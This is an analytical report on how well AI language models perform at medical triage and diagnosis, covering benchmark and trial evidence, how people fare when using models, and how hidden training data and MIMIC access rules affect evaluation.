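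Under-triage and over-triage were more evenly balanced in the July 2026 test by Xiao and colleagues, where the chatbots answered respiratory questions freely. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged seven of the 150 questions and over-triaged eight. On the 50 high-risk questions, it under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. Even ChatGPT's 8% would leave many urgent cases under-triaged if it held for real patients, though with only 50 questions the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%.

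OpenAI has also replaced the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when a user may need urgent care. In the company's own evaluation, doctors found fewer missed warning signs in its replies than in replies from older models or other doctors. In July, OpenAI opened the health feature to American users, with GPT-5.5 Instant for free accounts and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The 52% figure from the January test therefore no longer describes the product. Neither announcement reports a repeat of that test, and no public evidence shows what the figure would be now.

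### Why the two main studies point in opposite directions

Both GPT-4-turbo and ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in some cases and too little in others. GPT-4-turbo recommended admission for too many patients but failed to recommend antibiotics for many patients who received them. ChatGPT Health sent too few emergencies to hospital and over-triaged most of the non-urgent cases.

The remaining difference could come from the model, the input or the answer format, because all three differ between the studies. Williams and colleagues used doctors' notes on people already in an emergency department and asked a yes-or-no question. Ramaswamy and colleagues used messages written as if by patients and offered four levels. A model that tends to choose the middle of a four-level scale will both under-triage emergencies and over-triage mild cases, but a yes-or-no question has no middle option.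 The standard for a correct answer also differed: one study used what doctors had done and the other used guidelines. Nobody has run one study's model on the other's cases, so the published evidence doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

It does show that each of the three can change the result on its own:

- **Model.** Six newer models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in all 12 runs, using the original message and answer form. ChatGPT Health had done so in only three of 16 responses.
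- **Input.** Adding measurements cut ChatGPT Health's over-triage of mild cases from 95% to 34%.
- **Answer format.** On another asthma case, written for the replication, Gemini 3.1 Pro advised emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models advised it every time in both formats.

The first comparison is the most useful for judging ChatGPT Health. Other models could pick the right letter from the same message, so the format alone can't explain why ChatGPT Health failed on that patient. The comparison is imperfect because most of the 16 messages given to ChatGPT Health varied the patient's background or added a comment, but ChatGPT Health also chose the lower level on the plain version.

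### A test from Nigerian primary care

Needless referrals matter more where hospitals have little spare capacity. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested models on 200 synthetic cases of illness with fever, built from statistics on 1,200 real visits to 19 primary health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. Each model had to choose between treating the patient at the centre, referring them to hospital the same day and referring them immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only proprietary model, as Meta's two Llama models have public weights.

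| Right decision | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4.6, correct | Llama 3.3 70B, correct | Llama 3.1 8B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer now | 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| Refer today | 60 | 5 | 5 | 31 |
| Treat here | 40 | 21 | 31 | 38 |
| All | 200 | 63% | 68% | 46% |

Claude identified every emergency but also chose immediate referral for 51 of the 60 patients who only needed referral that day. The small Llama model made the opposite error, downgrading 77 of the 100 emergencies to "refer today". The benchmark's first version counted such downgrades as safe, so it gave all three models a perfect safety score.

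Gabriel and Olawuyi work for Iyawo Health, which sells triage software to such centres. Half of their cases are emergencies, far more than a clinic would normally see. They assign each error a penalty, such as 20 for treating an emergency at the centre, 8 for referring it the same day instead of immediately, and 2 for referring a less urgent patient immediately. Their ranking of the models by average penalty also looks wrong, because the averages they report put Llama 3.3 70B (1.86 per patient) slightly ahead of Claude (1.91).

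Their own counts give different results. Claude's errors on the "refer today" patients add 51 × 2 penalty points for immediate referrals and 4 × 5 for patients kept at the centre, or 122 in total. Its 19 needless referrals of patients whom the centre could have treated add between 19 and 57 more, depending on how urgent the referrals were. The average penalty over 200 patients is therefore between 0.71 and 0.90. The same calculation gives between 0.91 and 1.00 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Claude does better. Referring everyone immediately would give an average of 1.20, so Claude is also better than no triage at all, but by much less than its perfect record on emergencies suggests.

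## Do doctors and patients decide better when they use these models?

People who use these models gain much less than the models' scores suggest, and sometimes nothing. On their own, three models each named a relevant illness in more than 90% of written cases. Members of the public using those models named one in about a third of cases, less often than people without a chatbot. In Kenyan clinics, a tool built on GPT-4o improved what clinicians wrote in the record, but a randomised trial did not show that it reduced treatment failures.

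### The best score for a system working alone

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reported the strongest result for AI working without doctors. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents discuss a case as a panel of doctors might. It found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians found it in 36%. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

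Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, explain how a simulated case runs:

1. The system being tested reads a short summary that doesn't give the diagnosis away.
2. At each turn, it asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.
3. A second program, the gatekeeper, knows the whole case and answers the questions. If the case has no result for a test, the gatekeeper invents a realistic one.
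4. A third program compares the final diagnosis with the true one on a scale from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

This task is harder and more realistic than picking from a list of answers. The study's 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, argues that one-turn multiple-choice questions can hide faults such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately.

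*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. The 36% is the fairer comparison because doctors can look things up at work. But these physicians were generalists working alone. Park (2026) reports for the Korean outlet iNews24 that TechCrunch objected to the comparison because specialists or teams handle cases this difficult in a real hospital.

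In the simulation, the gatekeeper also answers every question clearly from a finished case report, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or get worse while waiting for a scan. Every journal case has a diagnosis that somebody thought worth publishing, so the test can't show whether MAI-DxO would leave alone the many patients who have nothing seriously wrong. No patients were treated, so the study didn't measure patient outcomes.

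The emergency cases come from MIMIC and are closer to ordinary practice. On these cases, the gap shrinks from 47 percentage points to 33. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC. Success there would be weak evidence that it works at other hospitals. Researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones, so that study won't measure how well doctors do with MAI-DxO's help either.

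Most of MAI-DxO's score probably comes from the underlying language model. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o on its own solved 49.3% of the journal cases and OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6%, while the physicians solved 20%. MAI-DxO's 83% is only a few points above o3's result, although the two figures come from different versions of the study. The panel of agents seems to help more with cost than with accuracy. A cheaper setting still solved 81% of the hard cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

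Findings from other studies conflict on how well models perform at the start of a case, when little is known. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases, and suggests that its second opinions may be most useful early on. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on tests by Mass General Brigham researchers of models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. All the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses beforehand.

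Both findings may be true, because a model can do better than physicians and still fall short of a textbook list, the standard used at Mass General Brigham. But people who consult a chatbot are usually at that early stage, so a score based on complete cases probably overstates how much the chatbot can help them.

### Why a person with a good model can still do badly

Three quantities are easy to confuse: how often the model is right alone, how often the person is right alone, and how often the person is right when using the model. Suppose the person is right with probability p and the model's advice is right with probability m. If the person follows the advice with probability a, whether it is good or bad, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, then

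accuracy with the model = a × m + (1 − a) × p

This is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the better of the two. To do better than that, the person has to reject bad advice more often than good advice. If they follow right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b, and their own mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the formula becomes

accuracy with the model = m × [a + (1 − a) × p] + (1 − m) × (1 − b) × p

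In this invented example, a person working alone is right 70% of the time, and a model that has all the facts is right 90% of the time.

| Situation | Model's advice is right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Person is right with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all the facts, often ignores the advice | 90% | 40% | 40% | 78% |
| Leaves out facts, often ignores the advice | 60% | 40% | 40% | 66% |
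| Leaves out facts, follows all advice | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gives all the facts, can usually tell good advice from bad | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |

In the first row, the person does much worse than the model because of the advice they ignore. In the middle two rows, an incomplete question makes the model do worse than the person, so consulting it leads to worse decisions, and the more the person trusts it, the worse they do. Even the skilled user in the last row only matches the model, because they lose almost as much by rejecting a fifth of its good advice as they gain by catching its errors.

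### Doctors given a model

The best-known trial of this question, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, is now dated. In late 2023, it randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through written cases using either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The trial involved no patients.

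*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes two other studies in which AI alone also did better than clinicians who had its help. In one, physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In the other, an older kind of AI read chest X-rays better than radiologists did, but its help didn't improve their readings.

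By the formula, these doctors either followed the model too rarely or couldn't tell when it was right. A newer model has a higher accuracy (m), but if a doctor follows only a fifth of its suggestions and can't tell good ones from bad, raising m from 80% to 90% makes the doctor right only 2 percentage points more often.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes Bean and colleagues' study as the largest user study of its kind. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. They had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

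Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, the open model Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before answering) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

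| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using any of the three models named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases. The control group named one in somewhat under half of cases, with odds 1.76 times as high. No chatbot group chose the right action in more than 44.2% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing, and none differed significantly from the control group.

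GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 95% of direct tests and 66% of conversations with participants, but at most 35% of the participants' final answers included one. The first drop may partly reflect the task, since the researchers asked the model for relevant conditions in the direct test, while a participant might only ask what to do about a headache. The second drop is harder to attribute to the task. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, only about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition listed one.

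### Where the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message left out information needed to identify the condition, and participants later mentioned further symptoms in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made it harder for the model to suggest other causes.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on an unimportant term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply to a participant in the UK gave part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency line.

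Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Models can answer the same message differently, so the difference in wording may not have caused the different advice.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose barely better than at random. This is close to the case in the first formula, where the person follows good and bad advice equally often.

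The University of Oxford's announcement attributes the poor results to the chatbots' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information". The study attributes them more to the exchange between person and model, and its figures support that explanation for identifying conditions. The models' own errors explain more of the poor results in choosing an action, because even when given the full scenario, GPT-4o was wrong in over a third of cases and Llama 3 in just over half.

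Participants in all four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. GPT-4o's users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but Bean and colleagues did not count the difference as significant. A cautious chatbot might have been expected to correct the participants' tendency, since many of the models in the triage tests recommended more urgent care than was needed.

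The participants were not ill, and Bean and colleagues note that fear and urgency could change how people behave. The study provides little evidence about rare diseases, where a search engine or common sense may be less useful. All three models are old, and newer ones may generate better follow-up questions when a message leaves something out. OpenAI says it built ChatGPT Health for that kind of exchange. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

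Their data justify that caution. They gave the models 236 licensing exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions for a scenario correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants did. They were also much too uniform: in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard, and didn't predict at all where people would struggle to name conditions. Tests with simulated patients, such as SIM-UT, may therefore miss the most important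 failures.

### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda and OpenAI developed AI Consult, which checks the record as the clinician fills it in and flags likely mistakes. The clinician can ignore these alerts. Michigan Public (2026) reports that AI Consult uses GPT-4o.

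Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. The study was large and took place in real clinics, but these error rates measure clinicians' decisions, not patients' health, and some of the researchers worked for the companies whose product they were evaluating.

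In a later randomised trial, run between April and July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) assigned 52 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because what a clinician learnt from the alerts could affect how they treated patients in the control group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

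The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favours the tool.

The raw counts instead show slightly higher odds of treatment failure with the tool (odds ratio 1.08), probably because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. In Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while in Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients in places like Kawangware are more likely to have a treatment fail or to report it, a difference between clinics would look like an effect of the tool in the raw comparison. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is not firm,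 because the direction of the result depends on the adjustment.

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents about five of roughly 20 treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial was too small to rule out the possibility of no benefit. If the estimate is right, the benefit would be well worth the model's average cost of four US cents per patient.

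Counting treatment failures within 14 days could also overlook missed diagnoses that do great harm over the years, such as a congenital heart defect. Michigan Public reports on a clinical officer who credits the tool with making her check an infant's heart, where she heard a sign of such a defect that a specialist later confirmed. She says the child "would have just gone home" on any other day.

### Better notes, but the same prescriptions

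The tool had a clearer effect on the records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan when the clinician had used AI Consult (odds ratios between 1.68 and 1.74).

The University of Birmingham presents this as an improvement in clinicians' decisions, which goes further than the evidence. The experts judged what the clinicians had written down, and a tool that checks the record can improve the writing without changing the care. Where Agweyu and colleagues examined specific actions, they found no sign of improvement:

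| Action | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics prescribed to patients with a fever of 38 °C or more | 79% | 76% |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| Malnourished child referred to a nutritionist | 29% | 34% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and several groups were small. The trial can't rule out modest changes in either direction, but it provides no evidence that better notes led to better prescribing.

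One reason may be that clinicians often disregarded the alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious ones and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts had been rated lower than mostly safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the 716 cases involved good advice, and the usual mistake was probably to neglect it.

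### Accepting wrong advice

Clinicians in the Kenyan review had little opportunity to make the opposite mistake, over-reliance, because few alerts were bad. The experts rated 31 of the 1,000 alerts as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate, so a clinician who followed every alert would have received advice that was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate about once in 24 alerts. Independent reviewers examined the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the trial and linked none to the tool.

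We can learn little from these figures about how well clinicians recognise bad advice. When nearly all the advice in a trial is good, researchers can't tell clinicians who check it from those who would follow anything. To find out, they have to mix wrong suggestions with right ones and count how often people accept each kind, which measures a and b in the formula directly.

The review also covers only cases in which the tool appeared. AI Consult is meant to appear only when needed, so a clinician may take its absence as approval and stop looking. This would fit one result in the trial, where clinicians with the tool identified 50% of the patients assessed as being at risk of diabetes and those without it identified 54%, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.023). But the trial made many comparisons, and one such result can easily arise by chance.

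Patients have fewer ways than doctors to catch an error. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but in tests, models often express almost as much confidence when they are wrong as when they are right. Another participant held back some symptoms and used them to check whether the model's suggestions fitted. A few noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it, so people without medical training can sometimes catch errors.

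If a doctor includes a wrong suspicion in the prompt, the model may repeat it, as GPT-4o often did when Lopez and colleagues gave it a doctor's misleading list. The doctor then mistakes their own guess for a second opinion. Because the model's errors are now related to the doctor's, the second formula overstates how much the two can correct each other. A doctor can avoid this by first giving the model only the findings, then comparing its answer with their own.

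## How does hidden training data affect the evidence?

Outsiders can't check whether a proprietary model saw the test questions or patients during training, so a high score on published material may partly reflect memorization. Low scores are more reliable, because seeing the test data in training rarely lowers a score. This possibility therefore gives little reason to doubt GPT-4's poor results on MIMIC-IV, but it makes the good results of newer models on MIMIC notes less certain.

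### How memorised items raise a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the test items and always gets those right, and that its accuracy on new items is t. Then

observed accuracy = c + (1 − c) × t

If a model has memorised 20% of the test items and gets 70% of new ones right, it scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76%, which is 6 percentage points too high. In general, the score is too high by c × (1 − t), where c is the share of items memorised and t is the accuracy on new items. For a model that gets 95% of new items right, memorising 20% of the items adds only one percentage point.

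An outsider can't correct the score for memorisation, because c, the share of test items the model has memorised, is unknown. If the model gets every memorised item right, an observed accuracy of 76% could mean that it memorised 20% of the items and gets 70% of new ones right, or that it memorised 50% and gets only 52% of new ones right.

Memorised outcomes would inflate an AUROC even faster. If a model remembers the outcomes of a share m of patients and gives them risks of exactly 0 or 1, it puts a pair of patients in the right order whenever it remembers either of them. With a true AUROC of A,

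observed AUROC = 1 − (1 − m)² × (1 − A)

With m = 0.2 and A = 0.70, the observed AUROC is 0.81, a gain of 11 points instead of 6.

That much memorisation of hospital records is unlikely. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and a patient's record appears in a few files at most, whereas a popular exam question appears with its answer on many web pages. A weaker form of contamination is more plausible. A model trained on papers about MIMIC may have learned roughly what share of patients in the dataset die or need dialysis, which would improve its calibration only on MIMIC. This could have helped GPT-5 in Turtel and colleagues' test on MIMIC-III notes.

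### Which test material is exposed

Exam questions are the most likely to be in a model's training data. MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions, has been public since 2021. Published case reports may also be in the training data, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases that Microsoft AI and Lopez and colleagues used. Newly written cases avoid this problem only until someone publishes them. The 60 triage cases used to test ChatGPT Health were new in January 2026, but other teams have since reused them, and later models may have been trained on them.

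MIMIC is better protected, because researchers must take a training course, obtain credentials and sign a data use agreement before they can get the data. The licence from PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the data, forbids them to share access with anyone else.

These rules don't prove that MIMIC is absent from a model's training data, because the records also spread in other forms. Wang (2025) extracted 22.6 million timestamped clinical events from 267,284 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries and released them as a new dataset. PhysioNet lists many other derived datasets, including one that rebuilds 500 MIMIC-III admissions as one structured file per patient. It also lists a large set of synthetic notes that language models wrote by rephrasing MIMIC, which a search for the original wording would miss.

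PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell researchers to treat datasets and models derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share them under the same agreement as the source. But a single researcher who doesn't comply can expose the data to web crawlers by uploading a derived file to a public code site or printing sample records in a paper's appendix. None of this is evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained on MIMIC.

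The third dataset in the ClinicRealm benchmark, records of Covid-19 patients from Wuhan, has no such protection. Zhu and colleagues note that the records are openly available on GitHub. GPT-4o's high score on them is therefore the benchmark's most suspect result, although the task was so easy that the model could have scored that high without having seen the records in training.

Zhu and colleagues recognise that proprietary models might have been trained on their test data and address this with a timeline analysis in their supplement. Such an analysis can rule out contamination only if a model's training ended before the data came out. The public dates don't show this for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. MIMIC-III dates from 2016. *Benchmarking with MIMIC-IV, an irregular, spare clinical time series dataset* (2024) dates the first release of MIMIC-IV to August 2020 and version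 2.2 to January 2023. Zhu and colleagues took their discharge summaries from version 2.2 and their structured records from version 3.1, which dates from 2024 but largely repeats earlier releases. Because the dates can't rule out contamination, the case against it rests on the data's access rules.

Hidden training data is also a problem with models that aren't proprietary. Zhu and colleagues could not remove patients who overlapped with the training data from the test of GatorTron and similar models, because the developers had not published which MIMIC-III admissions they trained on. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but not their training data, so a hospital that switches to DeepSeek gains control over the model but still doesn't know what it was trained on.

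### Asking the model to complete the text

The most direct test is to give the model the first half of a question or record and have it complete the rest. If it reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data. Dates in MIMIC are useful for this test because its curators shifted each patient's dates into the future by a random amount to protect privacy, so an admission may be dated in the 2150s. If a model supplied the correct shifted date for a patient, its training data would have to include MIMIC or a copy of it.

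Completing a short or ordinary passage is much weaker evidence that a model saw it in training. Hospital notes are full of template phrases, and a model can complete "no acute distress" without having seen the note it came from. Researchers can allow for this by running the same test on unpublished notes and comparing the match rates.

A model's failure to complete a passage is weak evidence that the passage was not in its training data. The provider may block long verbatim quotations, or the model may have learnt the answer to a question without memorising the question's exact wording. The test also requires sending part of the record to the provider, which for MIMIC is subject to PhysioNet's rules.

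### Comparing old items with new ones

A second approach compares a model's scores on items published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A sharp drop on the newer items suggests that memorization raised its scores on the older ones.

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 Japanese medical licensing exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.2% right, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%. These scores limit how much the models could have gained from remembering the 2019 exam. GPT-5 got about 29 questions wrong. Each year's exam has 400 questions, so even if all 29 errors fell on the 2025 exam, GPT-5 would still have scored about 93% on it. Grok-4, with about 35 errors, would have scored about 91% in the same worst case.

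Memorising the older exam therefore can't explain these models' high scores. But the 2025 exam took place in February, so it is a fair test only of models whose training data end before then. Providers choose which cutoff date to state, and they can add newer material in later stages of training. The two exams may also differ in difficulty, which would make their scores harder to compare.

This approach doesn't work with the existing MIMIC data, because all of it was released before the newest models. A hospital can avoid this problem by testing a model on patients admitted after the model's release.

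### Changing the question so that a memorised answer fails

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In their published example, a model that had only memorised the original answer, "Reassurance", would no longer find it among the options, while one that understood the case could still reject the others. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them.

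In March and April 2025, Bedi and colleagues gave six models both versions of these 68 questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning each time.

| Model | Original questions right (of 68) | Altered questions right (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 58 to 63 | 33 to 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 |

This report's table combines three models because the paper's text and table disagree about how many questions each model lost. GPT-4o lost 25 according to the paper's table and 18 according to its text. The published confidence intervals are also slightly off. Their limits are all multiples of 1/74, so the team seems to have calculated them on 74 questions instead of 68.

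Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops in accuracy as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns. That is plausible, but the drops don't measure contamination. Picking the best of several options is easier than being sure that every remaining option is wrong. A model may also avoid "none of the other answers" because it is rarely correct in exams. Doctors might do worse on the altered questions too, but the study didn't test any. The two models built to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, which suggests that reasoning ability explains part of the difference.

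Researchers could separate these explanations by making the same change to newly written questions. The drop on those questions would show how much harder the changed format is, and only a larger drop on the public questions would point to memorization. For example, if a model lost 16 points on MedQA and 12 on the new questions, about four points could be due to contamination.

### Testing on private records

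Testing on unpublished hospital records is the best protection against contamination. In Brown and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 ranked patients no better on MIMIC-IV than on private records from Vanderbilt. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but if GPT-4's training data included the MIMIC-IV patients, this improved its ranking very little.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's narrow win in Liu and colleagues' New York test is more informative, because the model is very unlikely to have won by memorizing data on Weill Cornell's emergency patients.

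The drawback of testing on private records is that other researchers can't check the labels or rerun the test when a new model comes out. Results from a single private hospital also can't show how much contamination inflated scores on a public benchmark, because outcomes for its patients may be easier or harder to predict. To measure that, a team would have to run the same task on MIMIC and on private records, and train a conventional model at each hospital for comparison. If the conventional model scored 0.85 in both places while the language model fell from 0.85 on MIMIC to 0.75 on the private records, memorization would be a serious possibility, but differences in how the two hospitals write their notes could also explain the drop.

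### How the rules for MIMIC shape which models get tested

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) prohibited researchers from sending the data to ChatGPT or through OpenAI's own API. It suggested four alternatives: OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure with human review switched off, Amazon Bedrock, Gemini through Google's Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude.

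The latest policy, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), no longer recommends any service. It strongly recommends models that researchers run on their own machines. Anyone who uses a cloud service must make sure that it:

- keeps none of the data
- doesn't train on it
- lets no employee read it

PhysioNet warns that a service advertised as "zero data retention" may still retain data through internal logging or caching, and tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they can't fully verify. Few researchers can inspect a provider's logs, so a strict reading of this guidance would rule out every proprietary service.

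The policy also leaves room for disagreement, because it first says that the data use agreement prohibits sending the data through APIs, then sets conditions for doing so. This helps explain why Jang and colleagues did not run GPT-5.1 on MIMIC, while others sent MIMIC records to OpenAI models through Azure. Zhu and colleagues finished their last runs on 21 September 2025, three days before PhysioNet published the new policy, so they worked under the earlier guidance, which named Azure as an option.

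These rules protect patients and keep the test data out of future training sets, but they also steer researchers towards open models. Every proprietary model in Brown and colleagues' study and the ClinicRealm benchmark came from OpenAI, so neither shows how Claude or Gemini would perform on the same patients. The chat products that patients and doctors use most are the hardest to test on MIMIC, because their providers may store conversations. To evaluate such a product, a hospital will usually have to use its own records, under its own contract with the provider.

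### Unknown populations and guideline editions

Hidden training data also make it harder to judge where a model will work. A conventional model usually comes with a description of the patients whose data were used to develop it. A reader can see that a risk score was developed in Boston, for example, and doubt whether it suits a clinic in Oyo State. GPT and Claude come with no such description, so the only way to find out whether they suit a group of patients is to test them on that group.

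Changes in clinical guidelines cause a similar problem. Since 2017, the main American guideline has defined high blood pressure as 130/80 or above, instead of 140/90, so a patient at 134/84 has the condition only under the new edition. A model's training data probably include both editions, along with years of articles based on each. Knowing the training cutoff isn't enough to predict which edition the model will follow, because older text may outnumber newer text even when the data include the new edition.

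*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* examines this problem in OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models, using two dated versions of guidance from the Infectious Diseases Society of America. It describes the danger as models applying outdated guidance "with perfect fluency". A user can reduce this danger by pasting the current guideline into the prompt and asking the model to apply it. This helps with treatment rules but not with calibrating the risks a model states, which requires data on local outcomes.

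### Errors that nobody can trace

When a conventional model makes a strange prediction, its developers can look for the cause. If they find that one laboratory recorded a value in the wrong unit, they can correct the training data and refit the model. Customers of a proprietary model can't do this. For example, ChatGPT Health sometimes treated normal potassium as reassuring in a patient with early ketoacidosis. The cause could have been a misleading web page, the way OpenAI trained the model to answer, or a lack of similar cases in the training data. Each would need a different fix, and only OpenAI could investigate.

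Asking the model where it got an answer doesn't solve the problem, because it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer. Products that look up sources before answering are easier to check, since a doctor can open the page and compare it with the answer. But the page doesn't show why the model selected it or how much the answer depends on it rather than on the training data.

A customer can work around an error by adding a rule to the prompt or having staff check that type of case, but can't predict which other patients the error affects without knowing its cause.

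### What providers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal, this requirement applies to models placed on the EU market from 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a summary to cover every stage of training, from initial training on large amounts of text to later fine-tuning.

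| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of large ones |
| Private datasets from third parties, without a commercial licence | The names only if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies |
| Users' conversations and other user data | Minimal information |
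| Text generated by other AI models | The names of those models, if they are on the market |
| Total size | One of three broad bands for each type of data, such as text |

Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or the individual works they used. The Commission's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it won't check whether a provider used a particular work.

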